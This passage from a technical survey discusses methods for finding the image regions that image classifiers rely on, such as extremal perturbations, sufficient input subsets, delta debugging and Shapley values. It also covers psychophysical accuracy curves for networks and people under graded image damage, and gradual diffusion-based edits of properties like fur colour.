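A region is sufficient if showing it alone keeps the decision, as a minimal image does. A region is necessary if removing it from the whole picture changes the decision. If both tests fill the hidden area the same way, a region is necessary exactly when the rest of the picture is not sufficient.

The smallest sufficient region and the smallest necessary region can be very different. Suppose that a classifier recognises a face by its eyes, and that each eye covers 5% of the picture:

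| Rule the classifier follows | Smallest sufficient region | Smallest necessary region |
|---|---|---|
| Either eye is enough | One eye, 5% | Both eyes, 10% |
| Both eyes must be visible | Both eyes, 10% | One eye, 5% |

This is why removing parts from a whole picture and adding them to an empty one give different flip points. If either eye is enough for the decision and each covers 5% of the picture, removing the eyes first changes the decision when 10% of the picture is gone. Starting with an empty picture and restoring the eyes first brings the decision back when 5% is restored and 95% is still missing. Both results are correct, since removal measures how much must be hidden to change the decision and restoration measures how much must be visible to produce it.

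The sizes of the two regions also limit when the flip can occur in any other order of removal. The decision can't change until the removed area is at least as large as the smallest necessary region, and it must have changed once the visible area is smaller than the smallest sufficient region. In the either-eye example, the first flip can therefore come anywhere between 10% and just over 95% removal, depending on the order.

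In *Logic Rule Guided Attribution with Dynamic Ablation*, An, Lai and Han search for both kinds of region with the same method. To find a sufficient region, they place four circles on the picture and black out everything outside them. The circles then move at random, and each time the network keeps its original decision, their total area shrinks by 5%. To find a necessary region, they black out the inside of the circles instead and require the decision to change. For one photograph of an animal, the sufficient region included the mouth and the legs, but hiding the legs was enough to change the decision. This is like the second row of the table, where the classifier needs both parts.

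A random search like this can show that a region works, but not that it is the smallest one that does. There may be a smaller region that the search missed or that four circles can't cover neatly. The next three methods have similar limits, but they search more systematically.

### Extremal perturbations

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, fix the area of the visible region and let its shape vary. The procedure is:

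1. Choose an area *a*, such as 5% of the picture.
2. Start with a mask that leaves everything visible. Adjust it by gradient steps to make the target class's logit as high as possible, while shrinking the visible area to *a* and blurring the rest.
3. Repeat for larger areas. The experiments used 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%.
4. Report the smallest area at which the logit reaches a chosen cut-off.

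In symbols, Φ is the target logit, x the picture, m a mask and m ⊗ x the picture with everything outside the mask blurred:

m_a = the smooth mask of area *a* that maximises Φ(m ⊗ x)

a* = the smallest *a* for which Φ(m_a ⊗ x) ≥ Φ₀

Fong and colleagues call the mask at a* an extremal perturbation. To control the area, they sort the mask's values and penalise any difference from a list in which a fraction *a* of the values are 1 and the rest are 0. They also require smooth masks, because a search over all possible masks tends to find odd patterns that drive the output without showing anything recognisable.

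In most experiments, the cut-off Φ₀ was the logit for the intact picture. This is stricter than requiring the same label, since a region can have a lower logit than the whole picture and still get that label. Small regions often met the cut-off anyway. For a photograph of a porcupine, a region covering about 15% of the picture had a higher logit than the whole photograph. In the reverse test, which looks for the most damaging region to blur, blurring about 20% of the photograph lowered the logit roughly as far as blurring all of it.

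If the optimisation works perfectly, the first kind of mask keeps the logit as high as any smooth mask of the same area can, and the second kind lowers it as far as any can. Curves for other orders of removal, such as a growing disk, must then lie between the curves from these two tests, as long as they use similarly smooth masks and the same blur.

Fong and colleagues also report that the logit rose steadily with area for 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, and conclude that networks mostly accumulate evidence monotonically. The test was fairly easy to pass because it compared only the areas below a*. An image with a* at 10% had one area to check and passed automatically, and an image with a* at 20% had only two. Each mask also came from a search for the highest logit at its area, which makes a fall less likely. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the frequent reversals that Srivastava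 and colleagues found when they moved the edges of ordinary crops.

The grid of areas is also coarse, so when the reported a* is 20%, the true value could be anywhere between 10% and 20%. Fong and colleagues optimise each mask separately, so the 10% region may not contain all of the 5% region, unlike in an ordinary occlusion curve, where each step includes the previous one.

### Sufficient input subsets

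Without the smoothness requirement, the sufficient region can be much smaller. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, define a sufficient input subset as a minimal set of features that keeps the model's score above a cut-off when everything else is hidden. For a picture, the features are pixels and the filling is usually the mean colour. Their algorithm has two stages:

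1. Try hiding each remaining pixel, one at a time, and permanently hide the one whose loss leaves the score highest. Repeat until every pixel is hidden, and record the order.
2. Restore the pixels in reverse order, starting with the last one hidden, until the score reaches the cut-off.

The first stage continues even after the score falls below the cut-off, because hiding more pixels can raise it again. Hiding any one pixel in the final set would bring the score below the cut-off. But the set isn't necessarily the smallest possible, because the algorithm never revises its early choices of which pixels to hide.

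The number of runs grows with the square of the number of pixels. A 32×32 picture takes 524,800 runs, and a 224×224 picture would take about 1.3 billion. For larger pictures, the same four researchers developed a faster version that uses gradients to choose many pixels at once. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) applied the two versions to classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

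On CIFAR-10, fewer than 5% of the pixels were enough on average to keep the networks at least 99% confident. The remaining pixels looked like scattered dots. Four people who tried to classify pictures with 5% of the pixels visible were right 19.2% of the time, compared with about 94% for intact pictures. The results for ResNet18 were:

| Pixels shown | Accuracy of the original network | Accuracy of new networks trained on such pictures |
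|---|---|---|
| All | 95.2% | Not applicable |
| 5%, chosen by the algorithm | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| 5%, chosen at random | 10.1% | 51.3% |

On ImageNet, the network Inception v3 needed an average of 9.14% of an image's pixels to reach 90% confidence. Many of these pixels lay near the image borders. In a photograph of a pizza, they traced the plate and the table more than the pizza.

The networks find strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to people, which Carter and colleagues call overinterpretation. They argue that the pixels contain real statistical patterns from the dataset, because new networks can learn to classify pictures from these pixels alone. This shows that the chosen pixels carry information about the class, but some of that information may come from how they were chosen. The algorithm chose them by repeatedly using the output of a network that had processed the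 whole picture. Carter and colleagues used the predicted class to avoid leaking the true label, but the prediction is right about 95% of the time, and a new network could learn to infer it from which pixels were left. Rong and colleagues found the same kind of leak in masks made from attribution maps.

Another of their results fits this explanation. When they gave one ResNet18's chosen pixels to a second ResNet18, trained on the same intact pictures from a different random start, the second network's accuracy was only 25.8%. It should have done better if the pixels contained patterns that any good classifier learns from whole pictures. Carter and colleagues instead suggest that the dataset contains many usable patterns and each network learns its own. Both explanations could be true. A picture with 95% of its pixels missing is also far outside the training distribution, so the search has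 many chances to find unusual combinations of pixels that happen to work.

As with the maps that Zhang and McMillan optimised, the network may rely on other features when the whole picture is visible. It might classify a photograph as a panda from the face, yet give the same label when only a few pixels of bamboo are visible. Hiding only the bamboo in the intact photograph would test whether the decision depends on it.

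The 2018 paper partly provides such a test. After finding one sufficient subset, Carter and colleagues hide it and search the remaining pixels for another. They repeat this until the score for the remaining pixels falls below the cut-off. The hidden subsets together then form a necessary region, if the cut-off defines the decision. In the eye example, the algorithm would return two subsets if either eye is enough and one subset containing both eyes if the classifier needs both. It can detect a redundancy that a single occlusion curve would not show.

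### Delta debugging

Testing pixels one at a time is slow because most of them don't matter. *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) tries to discard large groups at once, using a method from software testing called delta debugging. Programmers use delta debugging to find a short part of a long input that still crashes a program. DD-CAM similarly looks for a small set of components that preserves the network's prediction.

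The components are parts of the network's internal representation near its end, rather than pixels. In a convolutional network they are feature maps, which are grids of responses to particular patterns, and in a vision transformer they are the tokens for the image patches. DD-CAM hides a component by setting its values to zero.

Khadka and colleagues explain the search with eight components, of which only 2 and 4 matter. The algorithm splits the set in half and hides each half in turn. If the prediction survives, it discards the hidden group and starts again with the rest. If no group can go, it splits the set into smaller groups:

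| Components left | Hidden in each test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 1–4 | Prediction changes |
| 1–8 | 5–8 | Prediction survives, discard 5–8 |
| 1–4 | 1 and 2, then 3 and 4 | Changes both times |
| 1–4 | 1 | Survives, discard 1 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 2 and 3, then 4 | Changes both times |
| 2, 3, 4 | 2, then 3 | Changes, then survives, discard 3 |
| 2, 4 | 2, then 4 | Changes both times, stop |

This takes 11 tests, more than the eight needed to try each component once. The method saves time when there are hundreds of components and most are irrelevant, because one test can then discard half of them.

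The result is 1-minimal, meaning that removing any one component would change the prediction. A smaller set may still exist elsewhere. For example, if component 1 alone preserves the prediction, and components 2 and 3 together also preserve it, the algorithm could return either set.

For networks that add up the contributions of their feature maps at the end, Khadka and colleagues test each map only once, in sequence. The result isn't always 1-minimal, although they state that it is. Suppose a network has a margin of −2 when all its maps are hidden, and three maps add 1, −1.5 and 3. The full margin is 0.5. Hiding the first map would make the margin −0.5, so the algorithm keeps it. It then discards the second map, which raises the margin to 2, and keeps the third because the margin would otherwise fall to −1. The first map is now unnecessary, since the third alone gives a margin of 1. Repeating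 the pass until no more maps can be removed would fix this.

After the search, DD-CAM turns the remaining components into a heatmap, weighting each by how much the predicted class's logit falls when it is hidden. Khadka and colleagues compared these heatmaps with those of seven related methods on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. DD-CAM did best in 15 of the 18 comparisons, which covered six measures on each of three groups of networks. On 1,000 chest X-rays, its heatmaps also agreed best with regions marked by radiologists. The shared area divided by the combined area was 0.263, compared with 0.181 for the next-best method.

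In the X-ray result, the heatmaps tend to highlight the diseased area. But a network can make a correct diagnosis for the wrong reason, and a heatmap that accurately showed this would score badly on overlap. DD-CAM also doesn't directly identify a region of the image that is sufficient for the decision, because a feature map near the end of a network can depend on a large part of the image, and its coarse grid has to be enlarged to make the heatmap. To test whether the highlighted pixels are sufficient, an experimenter would still have to show the network only those pixels.

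### Two eyes and the order of removal

All of these searches have difficulty with redundancy. Consider again a classifier that gives "face" a score of 1 while at least one eye is visible and 0 when both are hidden. If the left eye is covered first, the score doesn't change until the right eye is covered too, so the curve seems to show that the classifier uses the right eye. Covering the right eye first would put the entire drop on the left eye, even though the classifier and the picture are the same.

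Delta debugging has the same problem. If it tries removing the left eye first, the prediction stays the same, so it discards that eye. It then has to keep the right eye, which it returns as the minimal set.

The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, removes this dependence by averaging over all possible orders. For each order, it records how much the score falls when the experimenter removes a given piece, and then takes the mean. If v is the score with only the listed eyes visible, the value of the left eye is

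½ × [v(both) − v(right)] + ½ × [v(left) − v(none)] = ½ × (1 − 1) + ½ × (1 − 0) = ½

The first term is for removing the left eye first, and the second is for removing it last. The right eye also gets ½, so the two values add up to the total fall of 1.

This is fairer than giving all the credit to one eye, but the Shapley values are the same whether the classifier needs both eyes or can use either one alone. If it needed both, removing the first eye would cause the entire drop, and each eye would again get ½.

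Chockler, Kroening and Sun (2021), in *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers*, use a measure that can. They define a pixel's responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other pixels that have to be hidden before hiding this one changes the decision. Hiding those other pixels, or any of them, must not change the decision by itself. Applied to whole eyes instead of pixels, this gives:

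| Rule | Fall with first eye removed | Fall with second eye removed | Shapley value of each eye | Responsibility of each eye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either eye is enough | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both eyes must be visible | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

The pieces' responsibilities don't add up to the total fall, so they can't serve as shares of the score. But a responsibility of 1 identifies a piece that is necessary by itself.

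Softmax can make the eyes look more redundant than they are, as in Delaunay's example of two redundant cues. Suppose the margin is −3 without eyes and each visible eye adds 6. With two classes, removing the first eye lowers the probability by only 0.05, and removing the second lowers it by 0.9. The eyes are redundant for the decision, because either one keeps the margin above zero, but not as evidence, because the second adds as much to the margin as the first.

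With two eyes, four pictures cover every combination: both eyes visible, only the left, only the right, and neither. Testing all combinations soon becomes impossible with more pieces, since a 7×7 grid has about 563 trillion. The usual solution is to average over a sample of random orders, and 100 orders for such a grid take about 4,800 runs.

The same runs show how much the flip depends on the order in which cells are removed. For each order, the experimenter can record which cell's removal changed the decision. If the decision never changes back, the fraction of random orders in which a cell causes the flip estimates that cell's Shapley value, with the decision as the score. If a cell causes the flip in one chosen order but in only 2 of 100 random ones, there is no reason to single it out as the cause, because each of 49 interchangeable cells would cause the flip in about 2% of random orders.

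Random orders are only a guide to which pieces to examine. To test a particular piece, the experimenter should hide only that piece in the intact picture, then show only that piece. In the either-eye example, hiding the right eye alone leaves the decision unchanged, even though hiding it flipped the decision when the left eye was already hidden.

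## Accuracy curves for object and face recognition under graded damage

Psychophysics, a branch of psychology, studies how people's responses depend on measured properties of a stimulus, such as the blur or contrast of a picture. One of its main measurements is the threshold, the level at which people go from mostly failing to mostly succeeding. Some computer vision researchers use its methods to test neural networks. They damage many pictures by the same amount, measure the network's accuracy, and repeat this at other levels of damage. They call the resulting plot of accuracy against damage an item-response curve.

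### Measuring a threshold

In a typical experiment, the experimenter chooses four to ten stimulus levels in advance and runs 20 to 100 trials at each. Participants often have to pick from a fixed set of answers even if they saw nothing, a method called forced choice. This prevents cautious participants from lowering their scores by declining to answer, but it also means that everyone is sometimes right by luck.

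The experimenter then fits a smooth curve to the results, the psychometric function. Wichmann and Hill (2001), in *The psychometric function I*, write it as

ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) F(x; α, β)

Here ψ(x) is the proportion of correct answers at stimulus level x, and F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The four parameters are:

- α sets the position of the curve, and so the threshold, which is usually the level where F = 0.5.
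- β sets the slope.
- γ is the guess rate, which in a forced-choice task is 1 divided by the number of options.
- λ is the lapse rate, the share of errors that people make however clear the stimulus is.

If x measures damage instead of clarity, the curve falls from left to right and 1 − F takes the place of F.

Accuracy at the threshold depends on the task. With two options and a lapse rate of 0.02, it is 0.5 + 0.48 × 0.5 = 74%. With 1,000 options and no lapses, it is about 50%. Comparing two tasks at the same raw accuracy is therefore misleading unless the experimenter corrects for guessing.

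Fixing the lapse rate λ at 0 can distort the fitted slope even when lapses are rare. In an example from Wichmann and Hill, an observer in a 300-trial two-choice experiment makes no errors at the easiest level until the last trial, when the observer blinks and guesses wrong. With λ fixed at 0, this one error lowers the fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560, because a curve that rises to 100% gives an error on an easy trial almost zero probability. If the fit can adjust λ, the slope is 1.062.

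Networks misclassify some intact pictures, which affects the fitted curve in the same way as a person blinking during a trial. The ResNet-50 that Hooker and colleagues tested was wrong on 23% of intact ImageNet photographs. Forcing its curve to start at 100% accuracy would make the fall look more gradual than it is.

Wichmann and Hill, in *The psychometric function II*, recommend estimating the uncertainty of a threshold with a parametric bootstrap. The experimenter uses the fitted curve to simulate the experiment thousands of times, with the same levels and numbers of trials, and fits a new curve to each simulation. The middle 95% of the simulated thresholds gives a simple 95% confidence interval.

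Bootstrap intervals can be too narrow, partly because people's attention drifts, which makes their results vary more than they would if trials were independent (Schütt, Harmeling and colleagues, 2016, *Painfree and accurate Bayesian estimation of psychometric functions for (potentially) overdispersed data*). The paper's software, psignifit 4, estimates this extra variation and includes it in a Bayesian credible interval, the range that contains the threshold with a stated probability.

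Most networks give the same answer every time they process the same picture, so repeating a trial adds no information. The uncertainty comes mainly from the choice of pictures. Since the same pictures usually appear at every damage level, the experimenter should resample by picture, keeping all damaged versions of each picture together, and refit the curve.

### Two hundred levels of damage

RichardWebster, Anthony and Scheirer (2016), in *PsyPhy*, used item-response curves to test five ImageNet networks, including AlexNet and VGG-19. Their procedure is:

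1. For each class, find the picture for which the network gives the correct class its highest score. They call this the preferred view.
2. Damage the picture at 200 levels of increasing strength. The levels are log-spaced, meaning that each is a constant multiple of the one before, so most of them are close to the intact picture.
3. At each level, calculate the share of classes for which the network is still right.
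4. Smooth these values and plot them against the level.

They applied blur, occlusion, noise and changes in brightness, contrast and sharpness to photographs, which they took from the networks' training set to give the networks an advantage. They also rendered 40 three-dimensional objects, which they could rotate and shrink.

The networks did ordinary classification with 1,000 classes and a two-choice task. In the two-choice task, the network processed a damaged picture, its intact original and a picture of another class. Its answer counted as correct if its internal features for the damaged picture correlated more strongly with those for the original than with those for the other picture.

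In the two-choice task, accuracy fell to about 60% or lower for all five networks when the objects shrank to 20% of their original size, although the shapes were still clearly visible to people. Chance is 50%, so 60% is only a fifth of the way from chance to a perfect score. With 40 objects, a network that guessed every time would score at least 60% at a given size about 13% of the time.

In the 1,000-class task, accuracy fell quickly as contrast increased, but lowering the contrast had little effect until the objects were very faint. Scores for the dimmed photographs in the first section also stayed steady until most of the brightness was gone.

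Using preferred views makes the curves start high, but it also raises the threshold. In the first section's example, a picture with a starting margin of 6 flips at 0.5, while one that starts at 10 and loses evidence at the same rate flips at 0.83. The curves therefore show how much damage a network tolerates on its best pictures, which can differ between networks.

RichardWebster and colleagues also write that damage to a preferred view can only lower the network's response or leave it unchanged. This doesn't follow, because they chose the preferred view from a set that didn't include the damaged versions.

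They present the curves as a way to find the exact point where recognition fails. But each point on the curve is an average over pictures, one per class, so a smooth fall in accuracy can hide abrupt changes that occur at different damage levels for different pictures, as with the lens-finding networks.

### Smoothing and summary scores

RichardWebster and colleagues smoothed their curves by replacing each value with the average of itself and 14 neighbouring values. This makes an abrupt change look gradual, even if every picture fails at the same level. If accuracy drops from 100% to 0% between two adjacent levels, the smoothed curve takes 15 steps to fall that far, and its transition width is 12 steps instead of less than one.

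On a log-spaced axis, the width of a smoothed drop in percentage points depends on where the drop occurs. If 200 levels run from 1% to 100% of the picture hidden, smoothing makes a sudden failure at 50% look like a decline from about 44% to 57%. The midpoint is still correct, so the smoothed curve can locate an isolated step, but it can't show how abrupt the step was. Fitting a psychometric function to the unsmoothed values avoids this problem.

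RichardWebster and colleagues also summarise each curve by the area under it, divided by the largest possible area. They warn that for a type of damage with no natural maximum, such as blur, this number depends on where the experimenter stops. The choice can even change which network looks better, as two invented networks show:

| Accuracy | Area for blur from 0 to 5 | Area for blur from 0 to 10 |
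|---|---|---|
| 100% up to a blur of 4, then 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 60% up to a blur of 10 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

In the thesis *Psychophysical Evaluation of Deep Re-Identification Models*, Nicholson (2020) tests models that match pictures of the same pedestrian taken at different times or by different cameras. Nicholson fits a logistic curve to accuracy and reports its midpoint as a threshold, where accuracy is about half its value on intact images. Adding more levels of damage after accuracy has collapsed hardly changes this threshold.

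However, this threshold can make a poor model look robust. A model whose accuracy falls from 10% to 5% when 60% of the picture is hidden has a better threshold than one whose accuracy falls from 90% to 45% when 40% is hidden, although the second model is probably far more accurate at both levels of occlusion. Nicholson found that a weak ResNet-50 looked very robust for this reason, and recommends also reporting accuracy on intact pictures.

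The threshold also depends on what fills the hidden area and which way the mask spreads. Nicholson's models tolerated occlusion much better when the hidden area was filled with copies of the last visible row of pixels than when it was black. They also did better when the mask spread from left to right than when it spread upwards from the feet. An upward mask hides both shoes and then the trousers, while a sideways mask leaves part of each visible for longer.

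### Face recognition and blinking

Richard Webster, Kwon and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Psychophysics for Making Face Recognition Algorithms More Explainable*, applied the same approach to five face recognition algorithms. Such an algorithm gives two pictures a similarity score and declares a match if the score reaches a cut-off. Some people's faces cause errors even in undamaged pictures, because they fail to match themselves or match someone else. The researchers removed these identities first, so that any later failure would come from the damage:

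1. Compare all the faces with one another, and search for the cut-off that requires removing the fewest identities to eliminate all errors.
2. Remove those identities and keep the cut-off fixed.
3. Damage the remaining pictures at 200 levels, or 50 for computer-generated heads.
4. At each level, record the share of damaged pictures that still match the right person.

In the study's most surprising result, FaceNet failed earlier than OpenFace under most kinds of damage, and often well before all the other algorithms. Their developers described both programs as implementations of the same Google algorithm, and FaceNet had the higher reported accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard benchmark of face photographs, at 0.992 compared with 0.929 for OpenFace.

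Richard Webster and colleagues also closed the eyes of the computer-generated heads step by step. Closing the eyes severely reduced the match rates of FaceNet, OpenFace and OpenBR, an older program with hand-designed features. It hardly affected the deep network VGG-Face or a simple three-layer network.

A face recognition algorithm that ignored the eyes would pass the blinking test perfectly but might confuse more people with each other. The published pseudocode counts a damaged picture as a success if it still matches its own original, even if it also matches other people. The curves therefore need a second line showing the false match rate.

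The gap between FaceNet and OpenFace is hard to interpret for a similar reason. An algorithm can do well on the benchmark but poorly on the pseudocode's comparison, or the reverse. The benchmark tests whether an algorithm can match different photographs of the same person. The pseudocode compares each damaged picture with its intact original, which measures how much the damage changes the algorithm's output.

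The cut-offs may also have contributed to the gap. When several cut-offs require removing equally few identities, the search selects the strictest. Both programs kept all 1,000 photographs, so each received the strictest cut-off that required no removals. If a slight blur lowered a face's similarity to its original from 1 to 0.95 in both programs, a program with a cut-off of 0.97 would reject the face and one with a cut-off of 0.90 would accept it. Plotting the similarity scores, and choosing cut-offs that give equal false-match rates on ordinary photographs, would show how much of the gap the cut-offs explain.

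After seeing the curves, Richard Webster and colleagues examined the programs' code and training data and found three differences:

- **Training pictures:** FaceNet's developers had removed difficult pictures, such as partly hidden faces and silhouettes. OpenFace's training set came from two other collections.
- **Network design:** OpenFace used the design from Google's paper, while FaceNet used a newer one.
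- **Face alignment:** the programs used different software to find and align faces.

They consider the training pictures the most likely cause, since FaceNet had little chance to learn from partly hidden faces. This is plausible, but they didn't retrain either program to test it. All three differences occur together, so any of them could have contributed. The explanation also fits the blinking result poorly, because OpenFace did badly there too despite its different training set. A direct test would be to retrain FaceNet with the difficult pictures put back, change nothing else, and draw the curves again.

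*PsyPhy* has the same gap in its evidence. RichardWebster and colleagues concluded that training data matters more than network design because their five networks had similar curves. But all five had trained on the same data, so the experiment couldn't show the effect of different data.

### Human thresholds

Both studies also tested people, but at too few levels to measure a human threshold. In *PsyPhy*, 24 participants did five trials per type of damage at a single strength. They did better than the networks in most cases, but worse with reduced contrast and increased brightness. They chose among three answers rather than the networks' 1,000 classes, so guessing helped them more. Someone who recognises half the pictures and guesses the rest would score 67% with three options, but 50% with 1,000.

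In the face study, 14 participants also chose among three pictures. They did well with photographs but struggled with the computer-generated heads, which looked more alike.

*Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion* (Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2017) measured human accuracy over a wider range. Participants sorted partly visible objects into five categories, so the guess rate was 20%. They were right 80% of the time with 35% of the object visible, and 59% with 10% visible. Corrected for guessing, these scores are 75% and 49%, so the human threshold is about 10% visibility. AlexNet and other networks did worse than people at every visibility level below 40%.

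That threshold applies only to those viewing conditions. When a noise pattern followed the picture almost immediately, people recognised far fewer of the partial objects. They did better when a visible black surface hid parts of the object than when those parts were absent, so what fills the missing area affects people as well.

The networks' classifiers had also been trained only on whole objects, while people see partly hidden objects every day. *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away* treats training on occluded images as essential for a fair comparison between network designs, and the same applies to comparisons with people.

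Tang and colleagues suggest that people need extra processing steps to recognise partial objects. In *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026) found similar behaviour in a network that can vary how many steps it uses for each picture. The network used more steps as more of the picture was hidden, although its training pictures had no occlusion. Its processing times also correlated with human reaction times, but that comparison used intact pictures, so it doesn't show that people and the network slow down at the same levels of occlusion.

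### Recent models

*Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent comparison of people and models. The researchers drew everyday objects as dots or short line segments along their outlines, and varied the number of fragments in nine steps from 12% to 100% of the maximum. Fifty people and 1,038 models chose among 12 categories, so guessing would be right 8.3% of the time. Some models used their original ImageNet outputs, while others had a new final layer trained on 120 fragmented pictures at each level.

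These values come from the straight lines that Lonnqvist and colleagues fitted to accuracy against the logarithm of the number of fragments:

| Group | Accuracy at 12% of fragments | At 35% | At 100% | Fragments needed for 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 21% | 52% | 83% | 33% |
| Models with a new final layer | 25% | 35% | 44% | Not reached |
| Models with original outputs | 7% | 11% | 15% | Not reached |

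The average model has no 50% threshold within the tested range. With a new final layer, models started slightly above people but gained much less from additional fragments. A comparison at 12% alone would not have shown this difference. People always saw the most fragmented pictures first, so practice may have made their curve steeper. The researchers ran a control experiment with ten more people to check for this.

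Accuracy varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, came close to human accuracy without extra training. Among models with a new final layer, accuracy correlated strongly with the number of training images (0.81) and less with the amount of computation per image (0.33). Network design mattered less than either. Because the training sets varied, these results are much better evidence that training data matters than *PsyPhy* provided.

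Lonnqvist and colleagues also trained several copies of a small network on ImageNet, some with fragmented pictures added. The face study did no such retraining. The added pictures improved recognition of fragmented objects but slightly reduced accuracy on full-colour ones. This shows that training pictures can change a network's tolerance to this kind of damage, but not that they caused FaceNet's problems.

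Despite GPT-4o's result, newer models don't always match people at combining fragments. *GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether models can recognise a whole from local cues. On the same 60 items, two people averaged 66.7%, compared with 30.0% for Qwen3.7-Plus, 28.3% for GLM-5V-Turbo and 18.3% for GPT-5.5. Two people are a very small sample, and a single score per model can't show how much clearer the cues would have to be for the models to match people.

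High accuracy on intact pictures doesn't guarantee tolerance to occlusion. The orientation model in *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* was right for 79.8% of intact objects, and a rival model, OriAny.V2, was right for 76.5%. With 60–80% of the object hidden, the first model scored 63.0% and OriAny.V2 scored 70.6%. OriAny.V2 may have had an advantage, because its training data overlapped with the collection that the test pictures came from.

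Accuracy also depended on the type of occlusion. When a single black rectangle covered 70% of the box around each object, the new model's accuracy was only 44.0%. Accuracy fell to half its value on intact images at about 72% coverage.

For models that answer questions in words, the wording of the question can also affect the threshold. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) measures how faint patterns of different fineness can be before models stop detecting them. It averages each model's results over 25 wordings and plots them beside a standard human curve.

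A model's predictions of its own accuracy cannot replace a measured curve. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026), models predicted how far their accuracy would fall as image damage increased. For some kinds of damage, most of the 27 open models overestimated the fall, often predicting zero accuracy, although accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell only to the level of guessing. For nearly every model, the average fall of the other models was a better prediction than its own. Predictions from GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were much closer, but no better than that average.

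Blur or noise added to a full-size picture may not reach the model. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) reports that some models first shrink every picture to 336 or 224 pixels, which removes most of the damage. Shrinking a photograph from 4,032 pixels wide to 336, for example, reduces a 4-pixel blur to a third of a pixel. A person looking at the full-size photograph sees the blur, while the model receives an almost sharp picture. To compare human and model thresholds, the experimenter should shrink the picture before adding the blur and show people the same version.

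## Gradual edits of a named property

A mask that hides the colour of a dog's fur also hides the fur's texture and the animal's outline, because the same pixels show all three. Age is even harder to mask on its own, because it shows in the skin, the hair and the shape of the face. To find out how much a classifier relies on such a property, an experimenter has to change it and leave the rest of the picture alone.

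Image-editing models can change a named property of a picture gradually, at least roughly. They take a picture and an instruction such as "change the fur color to black" and return an edited picture. In *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, a 2026 paper at the computer vision conference WACV, Penzel and Denzler run an editor on one photograph at many strengths and plot a classifier's output against the strength. The plot is an occlusion curve with edit strength as the degree of removal.

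### Guidance scale as the horizontal axis

The editor is a diffusion model, which builds a picture by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. At each step, a network estimates the noise twice, with the instruction and without it. A rule called classifier-free guidance combines the two estimates:

combined estimate = e(z, ∅) + s × [e(z, c) − e(z, ∅)]

Here z is the unfinished picture, c is the instruction, ∅ is an empty instruction and s is the guidance scale. At s = 1 the editor uses the estimate made with the instruction. At s = 10 it multiplies the instruction's effect on the estimate by ten, which usually produces a stronger edit.

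An earlier version of the paper, *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (Penzel and Denzler, 2025), reports that the scale for the main fur-colour test ran from 1.05 to 14.7 in steps of 0.15, which makes 92 images from one photograph. Even the most weakly edited image has passed through the editor, so the curve does not include the original photograph. Adding it as a separate point would show how much the editor changes the vision model's output before the fur gets any darker.

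### The property gradient and the permutation test

Penzel and Denzler reduce each curve to a score, the expected property gradient magnitude:

score = (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_N|) / N

N is the number of images, and gᵢ is the slope of the model's output at image i, estimated from the neighbouring images. A score of 0.01 means the output changes by an average of one percentage point per step. Multiplying the score by the number of steps gives roughly the total change in the output, adding increases and decreases together rather than letting them cancel.

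The score therefore depends on the grid. Halving the step size halves the score, and so does doubling the range if the output doesn't change in the added part. The score also can't show whether a change is abrupt. An output that rises from 0 to 1 gets about the same score whether it rises evenly over 91 steps or jumps in one.

Random fluctuations can also produce a high score, so the paper adds a permutation test:

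1. Calculate the score for the outputs in their real order.
2. Shuffle the outputs among the edit strengths and calculate the score again.
3. Repeat the shuffle 10,000 times.
4. Call the effect significant if fewer than 1% of the shuffled scores are as extreme as the real one.

A smooth curve's real score is unusually low compared with its shuffled scores. If the output climbs evenly from 0 to 1 over 92 images, the real score is 0.011. Shuffling raises it to about 0.17 because very different outputs end up next to each other. An output that climbs evenly from 0.500 to 0.501 passes just as easily, because all the scores shrink by the same factor. The test therefore shows whether the output varies systematically with the strength of the edit, but doesn't measure how much it varies.

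The test is also easy to pass. Neighbouring images in the series look alike, so the network's outputs for them will usually be close whatever the edit changes. A stricter control would compare the score with scores for unrelated edits of the same photograph.

### Cats, dogs and fur colour

Penzel and Denzler trained three copies of a small network to tell cats from dogs. The unbiased copy learned from photographs with all fur colours. Another learned only from dark cats and light dogs, and the last only from light cats and dark dogs. The two biased networks were right 93–94% of the time on test photographs with the same link between colour and animal as in their training data. When the link was reversed, their accuracy fell to 46% and 48%, slightly worse than guessing.

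These accuracies show that the biased networks rely on fur colour in general, but not that it decides the outcome for a particular photograph. The researchers therefore took a picture of a light-furred dog and darkened its fur by degrees. In a separate series, they darkened the background:

| Network | Fur score | Prediction changes | Background score | Prediction changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.0099 | No | 0.00060 | No |
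| Trained on dark cats | 0.0109 | Yes | 0.00006 | No |
| Trained on dark dogs | 0.0110 | Yes | 0.00013 | No |

All six effects were statistically significant, but significance here is almost no guide to importance. For the network trained on dark cats, a background score of 0.00006 amounts to only about half a percentage point over a series of 92 images.

Both biased networks followed the fur colour. As the dog darkened, the network trained on dark cats changed its answer from "dog" to "cat", and the one trained on dark dogs changed from "cat" to "dog". Because all the networks processed the same images, these opposite flips are good evidence that colour was the cause. If the editor had accidentally made the dog's face more like a cat's, both networks would have been pushed towards "cat".

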